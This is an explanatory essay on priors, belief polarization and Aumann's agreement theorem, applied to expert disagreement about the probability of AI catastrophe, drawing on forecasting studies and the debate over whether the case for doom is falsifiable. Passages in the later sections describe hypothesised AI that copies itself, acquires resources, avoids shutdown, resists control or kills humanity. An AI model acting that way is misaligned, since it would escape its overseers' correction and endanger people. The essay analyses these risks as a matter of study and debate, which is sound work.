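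The ratings alone do not prove irrationality, since a surprising result is a legitimate reason to trust a study less. It is harder to explain why the same evidence would make both sides more confident. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found the same pattern, but they argue that it does not show that the evidence made both sides more confident. Every participant saw both studies, so there was no comparison group, and participants estimated their own change of mind. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found polarization.

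Guess and Coppock's version of the experiment, which had 686 participants (the corrected count in the paper's *Errata*), randomly varied how many of the two reports favoured deterrence. Their estimates imply that reading two reports in favour, rather than two against, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale. The effect was nearly the same for supporters and opponents. They also ran experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, they found that 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, but only 11 were statistically significant, and the effects on gun control were mostly very small. Averages like these could hide a minority whose beliefs moved against the evidence, and they do not show that people moved as far as they should have.

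Other work also suggests that backfiring is unusual. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization after mixed evidence was real but infrequent. They distinguished between people whose moderate views became extreme and people who started out neutral and merely formed an opinion. *Confronting Core Issues* describes a harder test, in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against each participant's most important political positions. Participants became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. This fits Alexander's suggestion that strong emotion helps to trap a belief, but it also suggests that ordinary counterarguments seldom have that effect.

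### When the same evidence should push people apart

Even when people polarize, they may be reasoning well. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. The same position shifts their beliefs in opposite directions because they have different background beliefs about who is playing white.

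Jern and colleagues prove that if two people differ only in how likely they think a claim is, and agree on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, the evidence must move their beliefs in the same direction. It can move them in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

The students in 1979 may have disagreed in this way. Jern and colleagues suggest that a student might have thought researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most of them were on the other side. For example, a supporter of the death penalty might expect a study to report deterrence 40% of the time if deterrence is real, but only 10% if it is not. A study that reports deterrence then favours it by 4 to 1, while a study that does not report it counts against it by only 3 to 2. Together the two studies favour deterrence by 8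 to 3, so a supporter who was 70% confident in deterrence should become about 86% confident. An opponent with the mirror-image suspicion should fall from 30% to about 14%. Nobody knows whether the students reasoned like this, but the same reports could have made both groups more confident in their own views without either making an error.

In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025) tested a case where polarization is the right response. They asked 314 American adults to diagnose a patient with one of four invented diseases, two of one type (here called A) and two of another (B). A test identified the correct disease 70% of the time. Participants saw different graphs of how common each disease was, so some started out favouring type A and others type B.

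In one condition, the patient's two test results conflicted, each naming a disease of a different type. The graphs showed one of these diseases as common and the other as rare for one group of participants, and the reverse for the other group. The result naming the common disease was more likely to be right, so each group had good reason to become more confident in the type it already favoured. An ideal Bayesian who was initially 65% confident in one type would rise to 83%, and one who was initially 35% confident in that type would fall to 17%.

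In that condition, 44.8% of participants became more confident in their initial view, compared with 30.5% of a control group whose test results gave no reason to change. However, the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. People polarized less than the evidence warranted, and the model that best fitted their answers tracked only two hypotheses at a time. This suggests that limited attention can sometimes make people too moderate.

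All such accounts face a philosophical objection. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that a standard Bayesian's current credence must equal their best estimate of what it will rationally be later. If Alice expects an hour of reading mixed studies to make her more confident, she should already be more confident. Standard models can therefore explain why two people moved apart, but not how this could be rational if each could have predicted which way they would move. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is not obvious how a person should respond to it.

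### Can "we have different priors" end an argument?

People sometimes end a discussion by saying that they have different priors, but a theorem suggests that this should rarely settle the matter. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

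Suppose two doctors share a prior of 1% that a patient has a disease. One has seen a single positive test and now puts the probability at about 9%, while the other has seen two different positive tests and puts it at about 50%. If each knows how the other reasons, each can infer from the other's estimate how much evidence the other has seen. Combining all three tests takes both doctors to about 91%, higher than either estimate, because each doctor's opinion was evidence for the other.

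The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Besides sharing a prior, both people must update correctly by Bayes' rule, learn only truths, and know what they know, and all of this must be common knowledge. Relaxing any one of these conditions can let people with the same prior keep disagreeing. But for someone who says "we have different priors", the main reply is to reject the assumption of a shared prior. Morris (1995) asked why economists readily accept that people have their own preferences but usually build models in which everyone has the same prior. Leonard Savage's theory, on which much of that work rests, derives both preferences and priors separately for each person.

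Robin Hanson tried to defend shared priors by asking where priors come from. If a person learned that someone had just altered their brain at random to make them believe that fleas sing, it would be irrational to keep the belief. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, generalises this into a condition he calls pre-rationality. He imagines an earlier standpoint from which a person does not yet know which prior they or anyone else will receive. The beliefs held from that standpoint are the person's pre-prior, q. For any event E, the condition is:

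q(E | everyone's priors) = the person's own prior for E

Hanson's condition requires that learning which priors everyone received would lead a person to exactly the beliefs they now hold. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. To meet the condition, each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only if a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior carries no further information about the universe. But if their priors differ because of a gene for optimism, the same rules of inheritance apply to both astronomers, so neither has grounds to think their own gene is a more reliable guide to cosmology. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarises the belief each would need as "my prior had special origins".

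The main objection came from Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong. Abram Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, discusses Dai's example of a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will expect heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3 on other coins. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to believe that the programmer's toss carried information about those other coins, which it does not. The robot breaks no law of probability, and Hanson's condition does not tell it how to repair its beliefs. Hanson replied that researchers can identify one requirement of rationality at a time without a complete procedure for becoming rational. Demski agrees with Hanson that something seems wrong with the robot's position, but doubts that the condition can bind agents who have no pre-prior.

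Hanson's argument makes it hard to be complacent about a difference in priors that comes from temperament or upbringing, because the person would probably have held the other view if they had been born with the other temperament. The argument does not prove that reasonable people must share a prior.

Aumann and Hanson use "prior" to mean the ultimate prior, and treat everything a person has learned as information. In conversation, "different priors" usually refers to differences in what people have learned. When a nurse and an economist say that they have different priors about a hospital reform, they mostly mean that they have had different experiences and read different studies. They can share some of that information, so the phrase should lead them to compare it. They may still reasonably end the discussion without agreeing, since nobody can pass on twenty years of experience in an afternoon.

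### Questions to ask about a prior

Someone who appeals to a prior should be able to say what number it is, what earlier evidence it came from, and what observation would shift it and by how much. Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a new diet works at 5%, because only 3 of 60 similar diets did better than ordinary advice in trials. The doctor also expects a good trial to find a benefit 80% of the time if the diet works and 10% of the time if it does not. One positive trial should then raise the chance to about 30%, and a second, independent one to about 77%. A critic can dispute the choice of 60 diets or the error rate of the trials, but this prior does not shield the doctor's belief from evidence.

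A rough number or a range will do, as long as it is definite enough for others to notice when it doesn't change. Asking about the earlier evidence helps to catch double counting, because that evidence may include the report under discussion. If the doctor cannot name any trial result that would change the belief, then something other than the low prior is sustaining it.

Sometimes people cannot name such an observation for the good reason that the rival views predict the same events for years to come. This may partly explain why forecasters who debated the risk of AI catastrophe largely failed to persuade each other.

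## Why do people disagree about the right prior for AI catastrophe?

Many people who follow AI can state their P(doom), an informal name for the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find the causes of such gaps by having the two sides work together.

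### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants read background material, debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025.

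The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
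| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group ended at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptics at 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832. Their odds differed by a factor of about 208, down from about 333 at the start. Moving the median sceptic up to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, which is more than two independent 10-to-1 results would provide but less than three would.

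The organisers picked these groups for their disagreement, so the gap between them is not typical of informed opinion. In the institute's larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The expert's odds were about 8 times the superforecaster's.

The two groups' opening figures were priors for the eight weeks of debate, but they were also posteriors, since everyone had thought about AI before and the sceptics had spent months on similar questions in the 2022 tournament. The gap between the groups could therefore have come from different starting points, different evidence or different views about what the evidence meant.

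The debate itself changed few minds. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4. The 2022 tournament had also changed few minds, despite four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents sifting evidence, but less so if they looked for support for what they already thought, knowing that no outcome would embarrass them soon. The forecasters evidently did not meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem, which rules out lasting disagreement among ideal reasoners with a common prior.

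Ignorance of the other side's arguments explains little of the gap in the 2023 project. The sceptics read those arguments and could summarise them well, but their estimates stayed near 0.1%. The 2025 survey of experts found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, but people who worry about AI are also more likely to study its safety. The 2023 groups largely agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces most of the dispute to predictions and ideas about cause and effect, and less of it to moral differences.

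Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future and wanted demonstrations. Two people who disagree in this way about what counts as evidence can read the same book and assign it quite different likelihood ratios.

### Did either side predict AI better?

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and domain experts had given 8.6%. Across that result and three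 AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate evidence. If they are treated as independent, their probabilities can be multiplied, and together they are about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts. But the rapid improvement of language models probably explains most of them. If they are treated as a single surprise, the figure is closer to 2.5 times.

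Even the larger ratio would be about the pace of AI, not the chance of catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were further off on some climate technologies. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk, so the check gives little reason to trust either side's figure for 2100.

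The pace of AI does matter to the risk, according to a newer survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey's forecasts of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. People who underestimated the pace should therefore probably raise their estimates. But moving from the slow scenario to the rapid one multiplies the median expert's odds by only about 5, far less than the factor of 208 between the 2023 groups. The 2026 question also covers disasters that humanity would survive, so we can't tell from its figures whether opinion about extinction has changed.

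### Which past cases count?

A forecaster can also start from a base rate, which has to come from a set of past cases called a reference class. People propose very different reference classes for AI.

If AI belongs with other new technologies, the record is reassuring, because most have worked out well and none has ended humanity. The rule of succession can turn that record into a probability, but the result depends on what counts as a technology. If humanity has survived a hundred technologies, the rule gives a chance of about 1% that the next one will be fatal. If it has survived a thousand, the chance is about 0.1%. The record is also biased, because people can only observe a history in which humanity survived.

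The sceptics in 2023 relied on an even broader class, the general tendency of the world to change slowly. The concerned group began with cases in which a more capable species arrived among weaker ones. For example, many of the large mammals on most continents died out as humans spread. The base rate of extinction in this class is much higher, though many species have survived alongside humans. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after examining more closely how often extinction had followed.

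AI is certainly a technology, but the two sides are arguing in large part about whether it will also become a rival to humans. Choosing a reference class therefore assumes part of the answer.

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no suitable reference class exists. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI, so analysts choose a class by intuition. They concluded that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can reply that every event is new in some respects and that weighing several imperfect classes is better than using none. A government that uses no estimate still has to decide how much to spend on precautions. This reply justifies making a rough estimate but not placing much confidence in it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies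 as much to an estimate of 0.1% as to one of 25%.

### When rival theories predict the same present

A poorly chosen prior for a coin stops mattering after enough tosses. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this will not happen with AI, and contrasts AI with an asteroid. No human has seen an asteroid cause a mass extinction, but astronomers can track one, and every measurement of its orbit bears on whether it will hit the Earth. Astronomers who start with different estimates therefore soon agree. But a theory on which AI eventually kills everyone and a theory on which it never does may both predict exactly the history seen so far. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so that history barely changes anyone's estimate, and people who start with different priors continue to disagree.

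One explanation is that people's priors depend on the concepts they think with, which work rather like a programming language. A common rule gives higher priors to simpler theories, meaning those with shorter descriptions, but a theory that takes a few lines in one language may take many in another. Someone used to thinking about AI systems with the wrong goals can describe a catastrophe briefly, while someone who thinks of advanced AI as a risky operation on a dying patient, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has, may need a much longer description. The length of the translation between the two languages limits how far their priors can differ, but the difference can still be large.

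If humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, that would do little to settle whether the risk had been 25% or 0.1%. The outcome would have had a 75% chance under the first estimate and a 99.9% chance under the second, so it would favor the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.33.

Evidence other than survival also bears on the models behind the forecasts, such as whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intended, or whether governments act after an accident. According to the essay, the two sides may read this evidence in opposite ways. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws, one side becomes more worried because it sees capabilities outrunning control, while the other becomes less worried because it expects the warning to prompt regulation.

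This explains how the disagreement could last, but it doesn't show that it must. The author goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would not change the priors. A theory that predicts disaster soon after AI surpasses humans would become very hard to believe if such AI had existed for centuries without causing harm.

The author proposes that rivals agree in advance on some event that would precede a catastrophe, and on which way it should move them. The 2023 participants had already looked for such events. Their best candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. This finding would raise the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought it had only a 1% chance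 of happening. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen. A few concerned participants said the finding would instead reassure them, because the testers would have caught the danger. Agreed precursors are worth having, but learning the answer to this one would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair on average.

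The essay also describes a problem with defining the event. Some people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent. Any rule that a computer could apply to simulated futures will therefore misclassify some of them. The 2023 project avoided this problem by requiring a collapse to last a million years. That definition is precise enough for a forecast, though some people may fear a different event.

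### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Critics of the most pessimistic view think its lack of testable predictions counts against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, make this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI with alien preferences, and that this AI will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, since developers trained the models to act that way. Barnett and colleagues object that no observation then seems able to count against the theory, and compare this reasoning to suspecting that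 a coworker who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line response on LessWrong, S.K. answers that no known model could take over or survive without humans, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that until then the case has to rest on logic.

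If the pessimistic theory predicts friendly chatbots as confidently as the optimistic one does, optimists cannot cite friendly chatbots as evidence for their view. But a theory that would have accommodated any behaviour must have spread its probability over many possibilities. Suppose it gave friendly chatbots a 50% chance and its rival gave them 90%. Friendly chatbots then favour the rival by a likelihood ratio of 1.8 to 1. A vague theory is hard to refute, but it becomes less probable relative to a more specific rival whenever the rival's predictions come true.

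The deeper disagreement is about whether people can learn much about stronger AI systems by studying weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that methods tested on AI too weak to kill everyone will have to work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can find and correct faults. If they are right, informative evidence should arrive in time to act on it, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people may have to rely on their priors.

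### Who has to prove what?

Where evidence is scarce, each side tends to say that the other must prove its case. People who worry about AI often argue that the chance of catastrophe is at least "nontrivial", perhaps 1%, and that this is enough to justify large precautions because so much is at stake. Critics call this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and object that the sceptic has to show the risk is lower when nobody has given good grounds for the 1%.

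The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends people who worry about AI catastrophe by pointing out that a negligible probability is also a confident claim and needs support too. Arithmetic partly supports him, since anyone with a credence of 1% in a theory that puts the risk at 10% must put the overall risk at 0.1% or more, even if every other theory implies no risk. A critic can still ask why the theory deserves 1%. That is a better question than who bears the burden of proof, because answering it requires saying what the theory is and what supports it.

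In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25% could be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it will not, with no ignorance, or 0.1% and 0.3% certain, with 99.6% ignorance. Policymakers could then see how much evidence lies behind the number, but not which evidence would change it.

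Dividing an estimate among several theories better shows which evidence would change it most. Suppose someone gives 5% credence to a theory on which doom is nearly certain, 70% to one on which the risk is 1%, and 25% to one on which there is almost no risk. The overall probability is about 5.7%, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the first theory, which the person thinks is probably false. If they learned that the risk under the second theory was zero instead of 1%, the total would fall only to about 5%. But if they found evidence five times as likely under the other two theories as under the first, it would fall to about 1.8%. They should therefore look hardest for evidence about whether the first theory is true, such as whether AI systems keep the goals their developers intended as they become more capable.
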